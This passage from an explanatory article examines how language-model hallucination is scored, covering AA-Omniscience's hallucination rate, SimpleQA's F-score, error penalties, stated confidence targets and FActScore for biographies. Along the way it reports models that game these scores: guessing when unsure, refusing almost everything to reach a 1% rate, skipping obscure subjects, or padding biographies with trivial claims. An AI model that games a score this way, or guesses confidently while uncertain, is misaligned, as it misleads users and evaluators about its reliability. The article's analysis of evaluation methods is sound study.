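- A response counts as not attempted if it says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment and then suggests two names, one of them right.

Let p be the number of partially correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. Then

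hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

Partial answers therefore count as failures but not as errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, 5 partially right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 15. Its rate is 30 errors out of 50 failures, or 60%. If the grader had marked the five partial answers wrong, the rate would be 70%.

### High accuracy with a high rate

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released just after the test, had the highest accuracy of any model so far, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. That rate applies only to the 47% of questions that Gemini failed, so it doesn't mean that 88% of its answers were false. Since 88% of 47% is about 41%, Gemini got 53 of every 100 questions right and about 41 wrong, and it abstained or gave partial answers on the other 6.

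Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%. Its accuracy was 16%, and it got about 22 of every 100 questions wrong. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are published, and the others are calculated from them without counting partial answers as attempts.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate per question | Error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
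| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% |

Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the five models but the highest error rate per answer, and the reverse is true of Gemini. Given one answer from each, Gemini's would be the better one to trust, although Haiku attempted far fewer questions, so the two error rates cover different parts of the test.

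Leaving out partial answers barely affects this reversal. Jackson and colleagues report that the two lowest attempt rates among their 36 models were 42% and 65%. Haiku's right and wrong answers cover about 38% of the questions, so the 42% is almost certainly Haiku's, which would mean about 4% of its responses were partially correct. Counting those as attempts would lower its error rate per answer to about 52%. Gemini's would be between 41% and 44%, depending on how many of its remaining 6 responses were partial answers.

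The rate is easier to interpret for models with equal accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, and Grok 4 had the lower rate on all three error measures. Any two models with equal accuracy will rank the same whichever denominator is used, as long as partial answers are rare.

The rate captures the change in Google's next version well. In an early 2026 table, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%. The newer model's net score, right answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions, was 33. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, roughly half of the 45% it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro but guessed much less.

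### The 88% and 91% in the press

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described the 88% as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that share is 100% for every model, because an incorrect attempt is a false response. The article added that a high value indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance, which is closer to the firm's meaning. It also attributed GPT-5's 39% accuracy and 81% hallucination rate to GPT-5.1. Those figures imply about 10 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions, yet the article lists GPT-5.1 among the four models with a positive net score.

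A later article in The Decoder, *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, reported that when Gemini couldn't provide an answer, it made one up 88% of the time instead of declining to respond.

Two articles from the education company DeepLearning.AI also define the hallucination rate differently. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* correctly gives the denominator as all non-correct attempts, including refusals. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports a rate of 88% alongside an accuracy of 54%. Those figures can't both be right under that definition, because correct and incorrect answers would add up to more than 100% of the total.

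In December 2025 a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, got a hallucination rate of 91%. The number spread on social media, where one post asked whether anyone could use the model for anything serious. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that the figure didn't mean 91% of the model's answers were false. The firm's early 2026 table lists the model's accuracy as 54%. At that accuracy, a rate of 91% means that the model answered about 42% of all questions incorrectly, and that about 44% of the answers it gave were wrong, the same share as for Gemini 3 Pro.

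TechRadar also wrongly described the failures as cases where the training data contains no correct answer or where there is no definitive public source. The questions came from published sources, and every one has a reference answer. Other models answered many of the questions that Flash failed, and Flash may well have seen some of the answers in training without being able to recall them.

*Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest*, in VICE, said that the model makes up an answer in 91% of the cases where it doesn't know one. It also quoted the firm's description of the measure as how often a model answers incorrectly "when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing the answer". This is the best of the press accounts, but it repeats the measure's built-in assumption that a model that got a question wrong didn't know the answer and should have declined to give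 one.

### When knowing more raises the rate

That assumption is doubtful, because the grader sees only whether an answer was right. A lucky guess looks like knowledge and drops out of the denominator. An abstention on a question the model could have answered looks like appropriate caution and lowers the rate. A model may also be confidently wrong for good reason, for instance if most of its sources repeated the same mistake.

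A model that never abstains has a rate of 100% however few questions it misses, even if answering every question was the best choice. Suppose it is 90% confident in each answer, and 90% of its answers are correct. Almost anyone would want it to answer, and it cannot tell which tenth of its answers are wrong.

The rate can also rise when a model learns something. Imagine a model that gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. It then goes through more training, and afterwards it falls into one of these two cases:

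| | Before | Learns 20 it used to decline | Learns 20 it used to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Error rate per question | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Error rate per answer | 43% | 33% | 14% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 75% | 25% |

In the middle case, the model gives 20 more right answers and the same number of wrong answers, yet its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 75% because the denominator shrinks from 60 questions to 40. A developer who looked only at this rate would conclude that the training had made the model worse.

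Artificial Analysis could reply that the model's behavior did change in the middle case, since it now guesses on three in four of the questions it fails, up from half. That fairly describes the remaining failures, and someone about to ask the model a question it can't answer would want to know it. But it is a poor measure of how the model changed, because the model guesses wrongly on exactly the same 30 questions as before.

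Ignoring right answers also has the advantage of making the hallucination rate less dependent on how many easy questions a test contains. For example, a model might get 50 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstain on 10. If an evaluator removes 30 easy questions that the model got right, its accuracy falls, and its error rate rises from 40% to 57% per question and from 44% to 67% per answer. Its hallucination rate stays at 80%. Harder questions can still affect this rate by changing how often the model guesses.

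Jackson and colleagues found that, among the models in their launch results, larger ones had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. They conclude that reducing hallucinations depends on more than size. That may be right, but the shrinking denominator could hide part of the benefit of size, because the rate doesn't fall when a larger model turns abstentions into right answers.

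### A one-billion-parameter model in first place

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues discuss this strategy only as a weakness of their net score, on which it would have ranked fourth of 36. They note that no model in their sample came close to declining every question, but six months later a model did come close.

In May 2026 the Chinese group OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. By September it had the lowest hallucination rate in the table from Jackson and colleagues, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%, for another small model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-1B declined to answer the "vast majority" of the questions and had a net score of -1.

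Those two figures are enough to work out roughly how much it knew:

1. A rate of 1% means that it gave wrong answers to about 1% of the questions it failed, so to at most about 1% of all questions.
2. A net score of -1 means that wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 1% of all questions.
3. Its accuracy was therefore close to 0%, and it attempted only about 1% of the questions.

Both published figures are rounded. At the rounding most favourable to the model, its accuracy was 1% and its attempt rate 2.5%, again leaving out partial answers. Even then, 60% of the answers it gave were wrong, and on a 6,000-question test it would have given at most about 60 right answers.

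In the same September table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy shows that it answered about 24% of all questions wrong, or about 73% of those it failed. A ranking by hallucination rate would put a model that knew almost none of the answers far ahead of it.

At least one user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face read it that way. The user asked why MiniCPM5-1B was beating the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, wondered if it was close to an ideal tool for retrieving knowledge, and offered to add the result to the model's description. The reply on OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page explained that small models can't reliably answer many of these questions and can get a good figure by refusing often. It said the figure should be read together with the answer rate and accuracy, which was why the developers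 hadn't advertised it.

Artificial Analysis was more positive, and described abstaining as "the more honest posture". This seems reasonable when the model is compared with others of its size. Models with under two billion parameters typically had net scores between -70 and -89, because they guessed at most of the questions and got nearly all of those guesses wrong. Someone who must use such a small model is better off with one that declines. But when a model declines nearly everything, its results don't show that it can separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

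OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, is a less extreme case. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, with a net score of -12. It was therefore wrong on 20% of the questions, and about 70% of its answers were false. Its hallucination rate was 22%, which the firm expressed as a "non-hallucination rate" of 78%. The inverted figure is even easier to mistake for accuracy, because a reader could assume that the model was right 78% of the time, when it was right on 8% of the questions.

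A very low rate can also come from faulty data. Artificial Analysis's early 2026 table listed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, though its rate at launch was 48%. The lowest rate in its table from that spring was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20, which suggests that the zero was an error or a missing value.

The firm responds that it has published the hallucination rate beside accuracy and the net score from the start. This helps, because the three figures together make it immediately clear that MiniCPM5-1B gets its low rate by declining to answer. But the firm's page also ranks models by the hallucination rate alone, and newspapers and social media posts tend to quote only that rate.

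### The standings in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1 of the test, which removed "saturated" questions, those that had become too easy to separate the models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* warns that this lowered most models' net scores, and that the drop doesn't mean the models got worse. Fable 5.1's accuracy instead rose slightly, from 67% to 68%, so the choice of questions probably wasn't the only difference between the two sets of results. The firm also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers had trained their models on the published questions.

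Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 had 50%. The page doesn't list every figure for each model, but most of the gaps can be filled. If r is the hallucination rate and s the net score, both written as fractions, then

accuracy = (s + r)/(1 + r).

Carbon had a net score of 54, so its accuracy was (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%. Argon wasn't in the top three, and the third-placed model had a net score of 46, so Argon's net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 49%.

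| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Error rate per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 4% | at most 46 | 2% to 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 54 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 48 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 46 | 22% |

Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, the Gemini models didn't get their low rates by declining to answer nearly every question. Carbon attempted about 63% of the questions, and only about 7% of its answers were wrong, compared with 21% for Opus 5.5. Using Carbon instead of Opus would give about 7 fewer right answers and about 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That tradeoff is attractive for many purposes, and no model on the test had offered a similar one a year earlier.

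Argon's first place is less impressive because, compared with Carbon, it gave at least 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions and at most 3 fewer wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was less than half of Carbon's, but on these figures a user would prefer Argon only if they thought one wrong answer outweighed three or more right ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with a rate of 59% at maximum reasoning effort. The 51% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came from the older set of questions. The number of false answers behind the 59% depends on accuracy. At that rate, a model that got 65% of all questions right would give wrong answers to about 21% of them, and one that got 55% right would give wrong answers to about 27%.

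## Single scores that weigh errors against abstentions

No error rate works well on its own, because a model can lower it by answering selectively. But leaderboards rank models by one number, and Wei and colleagues think such a number is very useful even if imperfect. Several tests therefore combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into a single score. To do this, an evaluator has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

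### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy with "correct given attempted", the share of attempts that are right. It is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n abstentions,

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

A wrong answer adds 2 to the F-score's denominator and an abstention adds 1, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than an abstention does. If a model attempts every question, its F-score equals its accuracy. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question and gets 30% right, for an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts gets the same score by answering fewer than a quarter of the questions, with an accuracy of about 18%.

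The F-score still rewards some poor guesses. Suppose a model is about to abstain on a question but would have probability q of being right if it guessed. Let D be the current denominator, 2c + 2i + n, counting this question as an abstention.

1. Guessing turns the abstention into an attempt, which raises the denominator from D to D + 1 whether or not the guess is right.
2. A right guess adds 2 to the numerator, so the average gain is 2q.
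3. The expected score after guessing is (2c + 2q)/(D + 1). This is higher than the current score, 2c/D, whenever q is greater than c/D.
4. Since F = 2c/D, the bar c/D is half the current F-score.

A model with an F-score of 38% therefore gains, on average, from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess with a better than 50% chance always raises the expected score, and call this a loophole. The proof is correct, but the loophole is larger than that. The best model they tested, o1-preview, had an F-score of 44.8%, so it would have gained from guesses with a 23% chance of being right.

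For example, a model that gets 30 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 40, has an F-score of 37.5%. If it guesses on those 40 and gets 8 right, its F-score rises to 38%, even though its wrong answers more than double, from 30 to 62.

A model with a lower F-score can raise it with guesses that are less likely to be right. Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2%, so even guesses with a 5% chance of being right would have raised its score.

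Guessing can lower the F-score if too few of the guesses are right. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to always make its best guess. The instruction raised the share of right answers from 16.0% to 21.8% and the share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right, a success rate of 9%. This was below the 12% needed to raise the F-score, which fell from 23.4% to 22.0% even though accuracy rose.

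*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA, kept the F-score as its final metric. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.6%, and it could have raised that score by guessing on questions it declined to answer, if each guess had a 28% chance of being right. The researchers also gave the grader a range of acceptable answers for numerical questions instead of a single figure. That change alone raised Gemini's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the 1,073 questions then in the set, so small gaps between models tested with different graders mean little.

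### A fixed penalty for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues also describe a score without the loophole. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p, where the evaluator chooses the penalty p. For c right answers, i wrong answers and n abstentions, the average score is (c − p × i)/(c + i + n).

If a wrong answer loses p points, a model with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − p(1 − q) from answering, which is positive only if q exceeds p/(1 + p). The model should therefore answer when its probability of being right is above 50% with a penalty of 1, and above 90% with a penalty of 9. Unlike the F-score's threshold, this one doesn't depend on the model's results on other questions. At a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, and none of the eight models in the original SimpleQA results came close to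 that.

A penalty of 1 gives the net score, which Jackson and colleagues chose as the main measure for AA-Omniscience. They multiply it by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers earn 0, the same as abstentions.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can determine which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. The penalty scores below are points per 100 questions, calculated from those figures.

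| Score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 38.4% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Penalty of 0 (accuracy) | 38.2 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 23.0 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 (net score) | −22.6 | −7.2 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | −144.2 | −79.4 | 0 |

GPT-4o has the higher F-score and Claude the higher net score. The net-score order flips at a penalty of about 0.38, where 38.2 − 60.8p = 28.9 − 36.1p. GPT-4o attempted 34 more questions in every 100 than Claude and got 9.3 more right, so its extra attempts succeeded about 27% of the time. At a penalty of 0.38, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 27%. GPT-4o is therefore the better choice only for someone who would accept an answer at those odds.

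At penalties above 0.80, Claude's score is also negative, and a model that never answers beats both.

### The score for silence

A model that abstains on every question scores 0, whatever the penalty for errors. At AA-Omniscience's launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above 0, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. A model that refused every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. It would also have tied with a model that answered every question and got half of them right, though few people would consider the two equally useful.

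Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the score could halve the penalty. A model that answers everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25, while one that refuses everything would still score 0. A smaller penalty would also change the order of real models. Calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, Claude 4.5 Haiku's net score was about −6 and GPT-5's about −10. With a penalty of 0.5, they would score about 5 and 14, so both would rank above a model that refuses everything, and GPT-5 would rank above Haiku.

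A model that answered no questions would place fourth, but this may not be a flaw in the scoring. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model, at least on questions like these. The test's questions are deliberately hard, and on an easy test a model that answered none of them would come last.

Models have also improved. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, so a model that declined every question would no longer rank near the top. It would still beat any model that gets more answers wrong than right.

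### Choosing the penalty

A more basic objection is that the choice of penalty is a value judgement. Wei and colleagues call any particular choice "somewhat arbitrary". Ravikumar calls it a leaderboard-design decision about how much error to tolerate in exchange for fewer abstentions.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the right penalty depends on the situation. Overstating an elevator's capacity limit does more harm than making up a meaning for an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks abstaining above answering wrongly but gives no numbers for setting the penalty.

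Ranking models by accuracy still involves choosing a penalty for errors, because accuracy is a penalty score with p = 0. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that this is the wrong default and one reason why hallucinations persist. When a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In their example, one model always signals uncertainty correctly, and a second is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The second model gets the higher accuracy score. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so models keep guessing.

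"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that appear on prominent leaderboards or are widely used. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses real chatbot conversations and grades responses on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful response, while a fair response with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

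This is an argument for some penalty, but not for a particular one. An evaluator could publish accuracy beside the error rate per question. Readers could then apply any penalty they chose to that set of answers, but there would no longer be a single score.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty before it answers. Each question would come with a confidence target t, an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. This is the earlier rule in reverse, since it sets the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above the chosen confidence. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3, which is the value in the 2026 version.)

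"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares benchmarks that state their penalty for wrong answers in the instructions to exams that do the same, such as India's JEE engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. A student who knows the rule can decide when a guess is worth the risk. If the rule is secret, students can reasonably complain that the grading is unfair.

Stating the target also changes what the score measures. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains scores best when it is low, so no model is best at every penalty level unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle be best at every level by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore accept that the targets may be arbitrary, or even random. They want to add them to established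 tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because they doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many scores that reward guessing.

The 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature*, calls these "open rubric" tests and tries them on four leading models. The experiment examines which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The results below are for SimpleQA, in points per 100 questions.

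| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score, penalty unstated | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The check reduced wrong answers and raised every model's net score, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check also helped when the prompt didn't mention the penalty (Gemini's net score rose from 43 to 52), so penalising errors in the score was enough to make the check attractive.

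Stating the penalty raised all four net scores by between 3 and 20 points, even without the check. Grok 4 gained the most and moved from last place to second. The experiment used each model's default settings and didn't equalise costs, so it isn't a careful ranking of the four. It does show that a net score can depend heavily on whether the model is told the penalty.

GPT-5-mini's result also changes under a stated rule. In ordinary testing, it was less accurate than the older o4-mini because it abstained so often. When both models were told to guess, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 21.8% compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

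The leading models did worse under larger penalties. They abstained more as the stated target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored below zero without the check. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above the target would score above zero on average, so Kalai and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

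In other experiments, models have responded less to the stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that wrong answers would cost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions came from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

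Differences in the kinds of questions asked may explain part of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues, whose models did respond. Models may be better at detecting when they lack an obscure name than when they have made a calculation error.

Abstaining more often doesn't prove that a model is following the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with stated targets. At a target of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that average to 91%. Abstention should increase as the target rises, but raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered it by 5.5 points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it.

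The models were mostly responding to the permission to abstain or to the restricted format, but an evaluator who tested only the 75% target with the extra line might have attributed their extreme caution to the penalty. The models abstained on 91% of the questions, so they had little room to abstain more, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% also barely reacted to a higher target. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

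Moon also tried applying the target outside the model, by making it answer every question and then hiding answers whose estimated chance of being right was below the target. The share of questions answered then fell as intended, from 46% at a 50% target to 4% at a 90% target. But the estimates had to suit the type of question. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another set about less popular subjects, the score at a 75% target was worse than if the model had answered nothing.

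Training with penalties for wrong answers has a clearer effect than mentioning them in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The version trained without a penalty got 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. With a penalty of 10, it got only 2.75% wrong, but it abstained on 34% of the problems and got about 63% right. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the penalty-1 version outscores the no-penalty version when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points. The penalty-10 version outscores the penalty-1 version only when a wrong answer loses more than about seven points.

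These results make it less likely that one model could be best at every penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that received the penalty in its prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the versions trained for particular penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success. It found that changing the size of the reward does little to help a model distinguish between confidence targets, so the training also controlled which targets the model saw over time. The resulting model learned to behave differently at different stated targets without a separate filter.

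Even a model that follows stated confidence targets well may guess freely without one. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident a chatbot should be, and that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use in this respect. Such tests could also check whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be, but the evaluator would again have to put a number on the harm.

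## Scoring biographies claim by claim

The scores described so far need a fixed list of questions, and a request for a biography comes without one.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed grading biographies one claim at a time. Its score measures factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a trusted source supports. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

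### How FActScore works

1. Ask the model "Tell me a bio of" a person who has a Wikipedia page.
2. Set aside the responses in which the model declined.
3. Split each remaining biography into claims.
4. Check each claim against English Wikipedia.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims. This is the biography's score.
6. Average the scores over the people the model agreed to write about.

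If the model writes m biographies, and biography j has n_j claims of which s_j are supported, then

FActScore = (s_1/n_1 + s_2/n_2 + … + s_m/n_m) / m.

FActScore weights every biography equally, regardless of length. Suppose a model writes about two people, with 25 of 50 claims supported in one biography and 9 of 10 in the other. Its FActScore is the average of 50% and 90%, or 70%, although only 34 of the 60 claims (57%) are supported. If the model declines to write about a hundred other people, its score is still 70%.

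In the original study, paid checkers split biographies of 183 people into claims and checked the claims, for about $4 per biography. The study tested two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which was not closed-book because it searches the web.

| Model | Response rate | Claims per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
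| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

The four columns from "supported" to "abstained" cover everyone the models were asked about, so they add up to about 100%. Dividing the supported share by the response rate gives the FActScore. ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 16 points on FActScore but by only 8 points in the "supported" column, where an abstention counts as zero.

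The same division shows that irrelevant claims count against a model. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%, because the system often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

Also, a claim marked "not supported" can still be true. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and confirmed 3 of them.

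### Pairs that change places

Min and colleagues then had language models split the biographies into claims and check them. Their best automatic checker came within 2 points of the human score for each of the three systems. They used this method to score 12 models on biographies of 500 other people.

Ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* (2023) reproduces the software's documentation, which lists the results. The table below shows seven of the models, all now outdated. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the final one is a rough estimate because it assumes that a model's long biographies are as accurate as its short ones.

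| Model | Response rate | Claims per biography | FActScore | Score with abstentions as zero | Supported claims per person asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 64.5% | 39 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 60.3% | 22 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17.1 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 10 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8% | 27.7 | 52.8% | 52.7% | 15 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100% | 16.6 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 8 |
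| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 35.7% | 18 |
| Alpaca 7B | 100% | 17.4 | 39.7% | 39.7% | 7 |

GPT-4 wrote 24 more claims per biography than ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the additional claims were supported. The two models still have almost the same FActScore, because it measures the percentage of claims that are supported rather than the number.

Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B also score nearly the same. Vicuna declined to write about almost a quarter of the people, and its biographies were three times as long as Alpaca's. Per person asked about, it gave about 18 supported claims and 21 unsupported ones, more than twice Alpaca's 8 and 9. If abstentions count as zero, Vicuna falls 12 points behind Alpaca 13B and below the smaller Alpaca 7B.

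Some of these rankings also depend on the checker. The scores above come from a checker based on ChatGPT. With the other recommended checker, ChatGPT moves ahead of GPT-4 (60.4% to 59.9%) and Vicuna 13B ahead of Alpaca 13B (40.7% to 40.3%). *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rescored ten of the models using only open models as checkers. GPT-4's score fell to 50.1%, but the ten models kept the order they had under the ChatGPT checker. A FActScore is therefore only comparable with others from the same checker, and gaps of a point or two mean little.

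### The penalty for very short responses

As *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, a response with a single correct claim would score 100% without some correction, beating a long response that is 99% accurate. The code that Min (2023) released for FActScore therefore reduces the score of any response with fewer than ten claims. It multiplies the score of a response with n claims by

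exp(1 − 10/n) if n is 10 or less, and by 1 otherwise.

Under the penalty, a response with eight claims keeps 78% of its score, one with five keeps 37%, and one with a single claim keeps almost nothing. The ten-claim threshold is about two sentences. The documentation says the penalty usually won't change the ranking unless a system consistently gives overly short responses. The published scores in the table above don't include the penalty. It would make little difference to the Alpaca models, whose biographies averaged about 17 claims. It also treats a biography with 11 claims the same as one with 60.

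The penalty doesn't apply to detected abstentions, because the code drops them from the average, along with any response that yields no claims. But detection is off by default, and the general-purpose detector only checks whether a response begins with "I'm sorry" or contains the words "provide more". If a refusal goes undetected, the software may split it into claims and grade it as a very short biography, which would probably score close to zero. A refusal can therefore lower a model's score or have no effect on it, depending on the wording and the settings. The documentation recommends writing a detector for each model.

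### Why measure only precision?

Readers can use precision, the share of a biography's claims that are correct, to judge how far to trust its statements. Precision is the long-text counterpart of the error rate per answer, except that it counts correct claims instead of errors.

Precision is also easier to measure than completeness because it requires only the text and a source to check it against. Measuring completeness requires a full list of the facts the text should include, which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as infeasible for open-ended writing. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well.

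They acknowledge that their precision score doesn't penalise a model for abstaining often or writing little, and they recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims beside it. Their example is a short, high-precision biography of Mary I of England that reports her exclusion from the line of succession but leaves out how she got back into it and became queen.

### Raising the score without knowing more

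A model can raise its FActScore by declining to write about obscure people. ChatGPT's score was about 80% for the best-known people in the study and 16% for the least known. Suppose a model with those two scores gets requests about 50 famous people and 50 obscure ones. If it writes about everyone, its FActScore is 48%. The score rises to 59% if it declines half of the requests about obscure people, and to 80% if it declines all of them.

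Stopping early may also raise precision. All three systems in the original study were less accurate towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because basic facts such as nationality and profession tend to come first and appear more often in training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. But brevity alone doesn't guarantee precision. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), a model trained to prefer the shortest responses made very few claims and still had poor precision.

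Padding works in the opposite direction, by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Ten claims is also the minimum that avoids the length penalty.

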